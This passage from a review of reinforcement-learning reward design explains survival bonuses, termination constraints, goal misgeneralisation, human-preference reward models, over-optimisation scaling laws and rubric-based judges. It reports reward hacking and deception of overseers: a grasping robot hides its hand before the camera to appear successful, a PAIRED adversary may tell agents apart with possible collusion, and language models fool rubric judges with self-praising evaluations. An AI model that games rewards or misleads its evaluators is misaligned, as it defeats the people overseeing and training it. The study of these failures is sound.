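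With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot that could wait for its survival bonus earns 63 points by waiting and 26 by reaching the goal at step 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal is slightly better, at 10.1 points against 10.0, but an agent would have great difficulty learning from such a small difference. The 10-point prize, discounted to the start of the episode, adds only 1.4 points to the return. Lowering the discount factor to discourage waiting therefore also makes distant goals harder to learn.

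### The humanoid that travelled on its hips

In simulated walking tasks, the designer usually ends the episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time, since a fallen robot seldom gets up and walks on. It also makes good steps easier to recognise. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, then thrashes on the ground for the rest of the episode and is penalised for the energy it uses. An algorithm that rates each action by the rewards that follow would count some of those penalties against the earlier good steps. Ending the episode at the fall keeps them out of the rating.

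Dharna and colleagues recount experiments in which Batra and colleagues removed this rule for a humanoid robot. The algorithm collected many different ways of moving, not just the fastest walk, and classified them by the share of time that each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that this share could not be 0 for both feet. Without the height rule, the robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, gliding along with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. An earlier algorithm of the same kind had found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet.

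The height rule therefore made learning easier, but it also required the robot to move upright, which the reward did not. This requirement is useful when the goal is a walking robot, but if the robot should be able to keep moving after damage or a fall, the rule excludes possible solutions before training has tried them, and the policy gets no practice in the states beyond the cutoff. The anecdote does not show that ordinary training would also have found the hip glide, because Batra and colleagues were deliberately searching for unusual movements, including ones with little foot contact.

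### Constraints enforced by termination

Recent work on robots deliberately uses episode endings to enforce limits on force, speed or posture. Conventional methods for learning under constraints often need a separate value estimate for each constraint. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler framework called Constraints as Terminations, in which a robot that breaks a limit risks losing all later reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) develops the framework further for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm.

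At each step, the algorithm calculates a termination probability δ from the worst violation at that moment. It multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The designer sets the maximum δ for each limit. For soft limits, such as those on joint speed and foot slippage, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues raise this maximum from 5 to 25 percent during training, so that the robot does not become too cautious early on. For hard limits, such as those on collisions and falls, the maximum is 100 percent.

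A single step at the soft maximum thus removes a quarter of all the reward from then on. If the robot stays at the maximum, the effect is like that of a much lower discount factor. With γ = 0.99, each further step counts for 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.74 times as much as the one before, which shortens the soft time limit from 100 steps to about 4. The robot may still break a soft limit slightly when the task reward makes up for the loss. Because only the worst violation counts, breaking other limits less seriously at the same time does not reduce the reward further.

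Losing future reward is a punishment only if that reward is positive. Designers usually discourage jerky movement or high power use by subtracting penalties, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that violating a hard limit shrinks these penalties too. Suppose an untrained robot earns 0.2 points per step for the task and loses 0.5 for using too much power. Its net loss is 0.3 points per step, and it can cut this to zero by breaking a hard limit, just as the robot with a step cost could by crashing.

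To fix this, they make every part of the reward zero or positive, so that a violation can only reduce the return. Instead of subtracting the power used, P, they reward low power with a term of the form exp(−P/μ), where μ sets the scale. This term is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as the power rises. They argue that the usual penalties undermine the constraints more generally, but a violation shrinks the task reward and the penalties by the same factor. It therefore raises the return directly only when the current and future rewards sum to a negative number, which is most likely early in training.

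A reward that is never negative also acts as a survival bonus. A robot that stands still scores well on smoothness and power use, so it earns reward at every step. This does little harm in the lunar task because success doesn't end the episode. The robot has ten seconds to bring its gripper to a target position and keeps earning reward for holding it there, so it gains by arriving early. If the episode ended on arrival, the same reward could teach the robot to delay arriving.

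In simulation, the trained robot placed its gripper within 3.2 centimetres of the target on average and never broke a hard limit. It also spent up to ten times less time breaking soft limits than a robot trained without constraints.

The choice of which limits to enforce determines how many solutions the robot can still find. *LoComposition* (2026), which also trains four-legged robots, uses this kind of termination only for operational limits. It lets the robot find its own gait, with the help of an energy term in the reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues are stricter about contact. One of their hard limits forbids the robot to touch anything with its base, head, hips or arm, which would rule out a hip glide at any torso height.

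## Does a more task-specific reward generalise less well?

Distance terms, size and time penalties, and termination conditions all make a particular task easier to learn, but they build in assumptions about the setting where the designer tested them. A reward given only for success relies on far fewer assumptions, but an agent that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from it. Designers therefore often give up some generality so that the agent can learn at all.

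The assumptions can do harm in two ways. A robot that moves to a new building keeps its policy, including any habits it learned from the reward. And a designer who trains a new robot, or retrains the old one in a new building, will often reuse the old reward, which may now favour the wrong behaviour.

### One task under four rewards

Suppose a robot has to drive to a charging dock 10 metres away across an open hall. It moves one metre per step and earns 10 points for docking. The episode ends when the robot docks or after 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted. Each row after the first adds one term to this success reward.

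| Reward | Change of map or robot | What happens after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | A much larger hall | Docking still scores best, but training may never find it |
| Success, minus 0.01 per metre from the dock at every step | A dead end facing the dock | Parking against the wall scores best |
| Success, minus 0.1 per step | A wider robot that sometimes jams in a gap | Risking the gap still scores best |
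| Success, with any collision ending the episode | A swing door in front of the dock | The robot can never arrive |

Under the success reward, docking remains the best behaviour after all four changes, as long as the robot can get there within 100 steps.

With the distance term, driving straight across the open hall earns 9.45 points. The robot could instead be in a dead end whose back wall is one metre short of the dock, with a way out that leads 30 metres in the wrong direction before turning back. The full route then takes 70 steps and loses 15.55 points to distance penalties, for a return of −5.55. Parking against the wall gives a higher return of −1.45.

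With the time penalty, suppose the robot earns 9 points for a 10-step route through a narrow gap and 6 points for a 40-step route around it. A wider robot jams in the gap in one run out of ten and stays stuck until time runs out. It still averages 7.1 points through the gap, so it scores best by taking that route despite the jams. Under the success reward alone, the longer route would score higher, averaging 10 points against 9 for the gap.

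Ending the episode at any collision teaches a robot to drive carefully in an open hall. But the robot has to touch a swing door to get through it, so every attempt ends on contact and the robot never practises pushing the door open.

Adding a term to a reward does not always narrow the range of settings in which it works. A potential-based distance term would have left docking as the best behaviour in the dead end. A term does harm when it rewards a means to the goal, such as staying near the dock, in a setting where that behaviour no longer leads to the goal.

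### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Designers seldom write down such assumptions, because they usually find their rewards by experiment. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 percent said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Repeatedly adjusting a reward after watching the agent learn could fit it to the learning algorithm as well as to the task.

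Booth and colleagues tested for such overfitting in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It gets hungry again as soon as it stops eating, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

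They trained agents on thousands of such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved during training. They then changed one thing about the learner and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the rewards stayed in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Change in the learner | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
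|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

One reward produced an average true score of 232,055 over a whole training run with the algorithm DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. The low correlations probably overstate the problem a little. Most of the 5,196 rewards were mechanical combinations of numbers that nobody would have chosen, and random variation between training runs also lowers a rank correlation. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, so quirks of learning don't explain all of those differences. But Booth and colleagues retested the most extreme cases with many more runs, and the differences remained.

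Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, then had an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward. They tried 4.1 rewards on average, and 97 percent of them added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

Overfitting was common. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly easy to fail, since a participant may have had good reason to tune the reward for a single algorithm. But the result does show that a reward published without its algorithm and settings may be of little use to others.

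Whether a reward worked also depended on the map. The intended behaviour was optimal under 83 percent of the submitted rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave half a point per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and a full point for being neither. Under this reward, the best policy was to go and eat when the food was close, but to stay at the water when the food was far away. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the longest route between food and water is nine steps, and an agent that sets out on it has a 61 percent chance of getting thirsty before it arrives.

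Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how people chose reward values. Most participants (83 percent) rated how good each state was in itself, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, as a survival bonus does. The study used one small world and one-hour sessions, so the percentages may not carry over to professional projects. Those projects are usually more complicated, though, and their designers often have no exact true score to check against.

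### The case for a tailored reward

The grid itself comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who used it to argue in favour of tailoring. They treated the designer's goal and the agent's reward as two separate things. The designer should pick whichever reward leads the agent to behaviour that scores best on the goal:

best reward = the r that maximises the expected true score of the policy the agent learns from r.

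An agent with unlimited experience and computation could train on the true score, but the best r for a limited agent may be different. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites this argument and its biological analogy: evolution selects for descendants, but people mostly pursue more immediate things such as food and love. In a version of the grid world without a fixed end, the best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave −0.05 points when the agent was hungry and thirsty but −0.01 when it was only hungry. This small difference led the agent to the water, even though drinking was not part of the goal.

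The robot in the hall shows why the answer depends on how far ahead the agent can plan. If the robot can plan only five steps ahead, it can't plan a path to a dock 10 steps away, so all its options have the same value under the success reward. Adding the distance term gets it to the dock. A robot that can plan all 100 steps doesn't need the distance term, which in the dead end would make it park at the wall when it could have docked.

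Overfitting can arise because the definition averages over particular learners and environments. If a designer averages over only the algorithm and the map at hand, the winning reward may do badly elsewhere. Booth and colleagues define an overfit reward as one that beats an alternative in the tested conditions but loses to it over a wider range. Their results suggest that some learners need a less tailored reward than others. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score itself.

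### How many crashes is a trip worth?

Nobody has a simple true score for driving, because designers have to weigh progress, safety, legality, comfort and cost against one another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving policies by reinforcement learning, and examined ten of them in detail.

At least 13 of the 19 rewarded a style of driving as well as its results. Some rewarded the car for staying near the middle of its lane, others for overtaking, steering straight or avoiding lane changes. Each habit is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car should move away from an erratic driver. One team reported that its racing cars missed the best line through bends because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

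Knox and colleagues separate reward terms that measure outcomes, such as fuel used or collisions, from terms that reward behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane. A fuel term may discourage the driver from accelerating, but if it is weighted correctly, it will almost never outweigh avoiding a crash. A lane-centre term has no correct weight, because nobody wants a centred car for its own sake. By this standard, a reward can be very detailed and still general if its details describe outcomes.

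They also devised two tests that need no training. One compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both returns scored the crash higher.

The other test asks what risk of crashing a reward would accept. It finds the probability p of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

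G(parked) = p × G(completed trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, loses 60 points for a collision and earns nothing while parked. A crash halfway returns 50 − 60 = −10 points and a completed trip returns 100. This reward passes the parked-car test because a crash scores below staying parked. But p, the probability of completing the trip at which driving and parking have equal expected return, is only 1/11, so one completed trip offsets ten crashes. For each crash to need a thousand completed trips to offset it, the collision penalty would have to be 100,050 points.

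Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still count as acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate for teenage drivers by 37. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The gap is large enough that neither point changes the conclusion for the other eight.

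A lenient penalty is useful early on because an untrained policy might learn never to move under a realistic one. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could instead start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. A penalty kept small to suit an untrained policy becomes too weak once the policy can drive. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error, which favours whatever penalty gets the current policy moving. The review covers research published by about 2020 and evaluates the rewards themselves, so it doesn't show how often the trained cars crashed.

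### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

An agent trained on a general reward may still learn a policy that doesn't generalise. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a simple platform game with a very plain reward. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and its only reward is a fixed amount for collecting a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent. The program can generate an endless supply of different levels, so the agent can't simply memorise a route.

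Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had been rewarded only for getting the coin, but going right had always earned the same return in training. Correcting the reward could not have prevented this failure, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

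An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The whole difference could be because the agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

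When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation increased this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

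Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why an agent may learn the wrong goal even when a few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. If the wrong goal fails in only 1 percent of training levels, an agent that pursues it perfectly still earns 99 percent of the available reward, so training that stops within 1 percent of the optimum may produce this agent. In two of their three maze tasks, agents learned the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1 percent was enough.

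The wrong goal an agent learns also depends on which features its network picks up easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour over shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes, though some shapes and colours had more influence than others.

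Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on two goals in sequence, and they often still preferred features of the first goal after training on the second. If both goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agent came to prefer it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second goal. A designer who inspects only the latest reward can therefore miss part of what the agent will pursue.

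### PAIRED and the search for telling levels

To add levels by hand that reveal whether an agent has learned the wrong goal, the designer must guess that goal in advance. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed PAIRED, a method that generates levels automatically. PAIRED was meant to produce training levels that random generation rarely would. For example, blocks scattered at random over a grid hardly ever form a maze. An adversary that only tries to make the agent fail doesn't help either, because it can make the level unsolvable by walling off the goal.

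PAIRED trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. The antagonist attempts the same levels, and the adversary builds them. The adversary and the antagonist both earn

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return,

and the protagonist learns to make this difference small. If a level is impossible, both agents earn 0 and so does the adversary. If it is so easy that both earn 1, the difference is again 0. If the antagonist earns 1 and the protagonist 0.2, the adversary earns 0.8. It therefore does best with levels that are solvable but that the protagonist hasn't yet mastered, and it has to find harder ones as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues report that protagonists trained in this way did better in unfamiliar test mazes than those trained on random or worst-case levels.

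The adversary's reward is itself a proxy, and it failed when the team tried PAIRED on simulated robots, where the adversary applied physical forces during the episode by changing the resistance of a joint. Dharna and colleagues report that the adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart, and that it pushed the protagonist much harder than the antagonist. This widened the gap between their returns without teaching the protagonist anything useful, and training did not work.

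The researchers never fully established how the adversary recognised the agents. The agents may have begun to visit different states, so that the robot's current position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist could then have helped by returning to states that the adversary recognised. This could not happen in a maze fixed before either agent enters it, because both agents face the same walls. Even without collusion, the adversary can no longer push the protagonist to improve if the antagonist stops improving, as *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out.

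Later methods estimate regret without an antagonist. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two that store levels and replay those with the highest estimated regret. In the task with cheese in the corner, agents trained with either method learned the right goal when only 1 percent of the underlying levels distinguished it from the wrong one. Ordinary random sampling failed at that share. The more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. With exact regret values, it worked at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

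However, exact values are available only if a program can solve each level. Otherwise, the method has to use the best return any attempt has achieved so far. This worked poorly in a task where the agent collects keys and earns reward for opening chests. The informative levels had few chests, so agents rarely achieved a high return there by chance, and the method underestimated how much return they were missing. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

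Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward remains correct in the rare levels, though they acknowledge that real rewards may fail there. If a level generator gave the robot in the hall a dead end, the robot would learn from the distance term to stay there. Varied training works best with a reward that measures results. Otherwise, any flaw that appears only in unusual settings will have more influence as those settings become more frequent.

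### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over the trial and error of designing rewards. *Eureka* (2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward functions as code. The system trains agents on several candidate rewards, then gives GPT-4 the results and prompts it for improved versions. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of robot simulations and on 15 of 20 tasks in another set that required dexterous hands. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the rewards were worse but still matched or beat the human-written ones on most tasks in the first set.

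Most of these rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. *Eureka* interprets this as the discovery of new design principles, which may be right. But a search that keeps whichever reward trains the best agent selects for the best reward for one learner on one task, in Singh, Lewis and Barto's sense. Given Booth and colleagues' results, an unusual reward that works well could also happen to suit a particular algorithm, simulator and set of training settings. High scores on the tasks used for tuning are consistent with both explanations.

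In 2025 Klissarov and colleagues compared several ways of getting rewards from language models. Müller and Kudenko summarise the results as showing that rewards written as code followed the true goals better than rewards based on the similarity between a state and a description of the goal. But code needs the environment described in useful symbols, such as the position of a gripper or the angle of a door. A designer therefore can't take a reward that reads the door's exact angle from a simulator and reuse it on a robot that has only a camera. The models also reasoned unreliably about how an environment would respond to actions. A reward's author needs to predict those responses to notice dead ends or states where an agent could collect reward by loitering.

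The most effective approach in the comparison was to have a model judge pairs of outcomes and train a reward model on its preferences. This reward needs no hand-chosen symbols, but it was noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Müller and Kudenko use the judgements as a potential, which keeps such errors from changing which policy is best.

To test whether written rewards generalise, researchers would have to freeze the reward code after tuning and use it to train new agents on changed maps, on different robots and with other algorithms. They would also need to train agents on the plain success reward and on human-written rewards under the same conditions, because a drop in performance might only mean that the new task is harder.

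## Do rewards learned from human judgement avoid the problem?

People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a reward for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips. This took 900 choices and less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward for backflips, and the resulting flip was much less elegant.

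A reward learned from human judgement is still a proxy. It can go wrong if people misjudge what they see, or if the model trained on their choices mispredicts what they would choose.

### From comparisons to a reward

In these experiments, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one or called them equal. The reward model predicted a reward for every step. Adding up the predictions over a clip gives its score S, and the model's probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

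P(A over B) = exp(S_A) ÷ [exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(S_B − S_A)].

Suppose clip A shows the robot turning halfway over and scores 2, while clip B shows it hopping on the spot and scores 1. The model then predicts a 73 percent chance that the person will choose A. Training reduces the loss −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the person chose. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores move slightly further apart. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the scores move closer together, with a correction about 2.7 times as strong. After many comparisons, the model can also score clips that nobody has judged.

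The policy then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions as its reward. Meanwhile, people compare new clips of the improving agent, and the reward model learns from these comparisons too. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. Developers train language models in much the same way, except that people compare two answers to a prompt and the reward model scores each answer as a whole.

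Human comparisons of clips determine only differences in reward. Adding a point to every step does not change the predicted preferences if the clips are equally long, but in episodes of varying length it would act as a bonus for surviving longer. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, but for a different reason. An ending after a fall would have given the agent information about the task that no person had provided.

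Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's score with a similar learning algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

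### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human feedback. The evaluators watched it through a camera, whose flat picture gave them little information about depth. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth.

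This failure can happen without any error in the reward model. A model that predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly would also have given the hovering hand a high reward, and more comparisons from the same view would have made its predictions more confident. The white lines worked because they improved the evaluators' judgement. In DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish such faulty feedback from poor generalisation by the reward model, which further feedback can correct.

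Evaluators also can't reward what a video doesn't show. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large joint forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a clip can't see the forces. This only made the comparison in their benchmark fairer, but a designer who wanted to limit wear on a robot's motors would need to show evaluators the forces or penalise them separately.

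### Measuring over-optimisation

Finding out when a reward model stops being a good guide requires measuring the true reward repeatedly during training. Paying people for that many judgements is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

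They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Either way, the answers move away from those of the starting policy π₀, and the usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) × log[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)],

summed over all possible answers y, where π(y) is the new probability of an answer and π₀(y) its original probability. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 1.8 for 16 answers to 5.9 for 1,000.

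With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data, separately for each method. For illustration, best-of-n selection could have α = 1 and β = 0.2.

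| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point, searching through more answers makes the chosen one worse. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the predictions held.

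Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score kept rising for longer. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Unlike in several of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

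Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would then still raise the gold score, by half a point on average for each extra proxy point. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where patterns it learned, such as longer answers being better, no longer hold.

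Later work has found similar curves in other settings. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that their results also get worse with too much optimisation. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law also includes the amount of preference data and explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

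A gold model is convenient because it always gives the same output the same score, but the curves only measure how badly a proxy predicts that score. A policy could get the highest score on a curve by exploiting the gold model's errors, much as the grasping robot fooled its human evaluators. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### Staying close to the starting policy

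Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that training maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is probably most accurate for answers like those it has seen, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

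*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A policy can then earn a very high average reward, with only a tiny penalty, by occasionally giving an answer that the reward model greatly overrates.

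For example, a policy gains at least 10 points on average if one in every hundred of its answers is overrated by at least 1,000 points, or if one in every 100,000 is overrated by a million. The KL divergence depends on how often the starting policy already gave such answers.

| Chance that the starting policy's answer is overrated by more than x | KL for a 1,000-point error, 1 in 100 | KL for a million-point error, 1 in 100,000 |
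|---|---|---|
| 1/x² (heavy-tailed) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| exp(−x) (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger and rarer, while the gain in proxy reward stays at 10 points or more. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes. With light tails, the same gain always requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues say that measuring the divergence in visit frequencies instead of action probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The χ² measure that Laidlaw and colleagues use with visit frequencies does better in this example, because it stays at about 100 in both heavy-tailed cases.

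The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high. But they concede that the errors don't seem to be independent in practice, and Gao and colleagues' curves, which eventually fall, also suggest this.

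They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 ordinary chatbot outputs scores that were roughly normally distributed. A deliberate search for overrated text also found little evidence of heavy tails. A policy that produced the best text from that search 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The catastrophe has therefore been proven possible, but nobody has observed it in these models. A designer can rule it out by capping the reward, though a capped reward can still favour the wrong answers.

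### More feedback, and less trust where the model is unsure

A team can correct the reward model as the policy changes, instead of restricting the policy. Christiano and colleagues tested this against runs in which they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In those runs, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and agents did poorly. In the game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same moves in endless rallies. An agent at the start of training can't sustain such a rally, so people comparing the early clips had no chance to rate one poorly.

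Gao and colleagues estimate what repeated feedback might be worth. If a team divides training into k rounds of equal distance and fits a new reward model for each, their formula predicts that the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k.

With β = 0.2 and d = 10, four rounds would add 2.8 points and eight would add 4.2. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, so these figures are predictions based on their assumptions that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under the formula, extra rounds also do not reduce the loss from random noise, which α already includes.

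Another approach is to train several reward models on different samples of the comparisons. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 2 and 1, and another answer 3, 3 and 3. The first answer has the higher average, 4 to 3, but two of the three models score it below the second. A cautious designer might subtract the standard deviation from the average, which lowers the first answer to −0.4 and leaves the second at 3. Christiano and colleagues averaged three models and used their disagreement to choose which clips to show people. In some tasks, choosing clips this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

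*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that gives a reward less weight when several networks disagree about the value of an action or when the annotators who rate the action disagree. In small grid worlds, the method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent compared with standard algorithms. It also kept safety violations near zero when the annotations contained up to 30 percent noise.

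Those annotators were simulated, and 93.6 percent is the best result, so the gain with real people could be much smaller. The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where the networks or annotators disagree. This fails for the grasping robot if every evaluator sees the same misleading picture, because they would all agree that the robot had grasped the object. Ensembles have the same weakness, since models trained on the same mistaken judgements tend to repeat them.

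### Rubrics and language-model judges

Since 2025, developers have increasingly replaced a single learned score with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula,

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ (sum of the positive weights), limited to between 0 and 1,

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Weights can be negative, to penalise unwanted behaviour.

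When a rubric adds up points, an answer can make up for failing a crucial criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 3 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about side effects, 2 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for a clear layout. An answer with only the right dose and the warning gets 6 of the 10 points, a score of 0.6. One with the wrong dose that meets all the other criteria scores 0.7. A designer can prevent this by combining the dose and the warning into one item worth 6 points, which an answer gets only by meeting both. This leaves the first answer's score at 0.6 and lowers the second's to 0.4.

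Policies can also mislead the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites He and colleagues, who observed models fooling the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work to their answers. It also cites a warning that gains measured by a model's own grading may disappear under a stronger evaluator.

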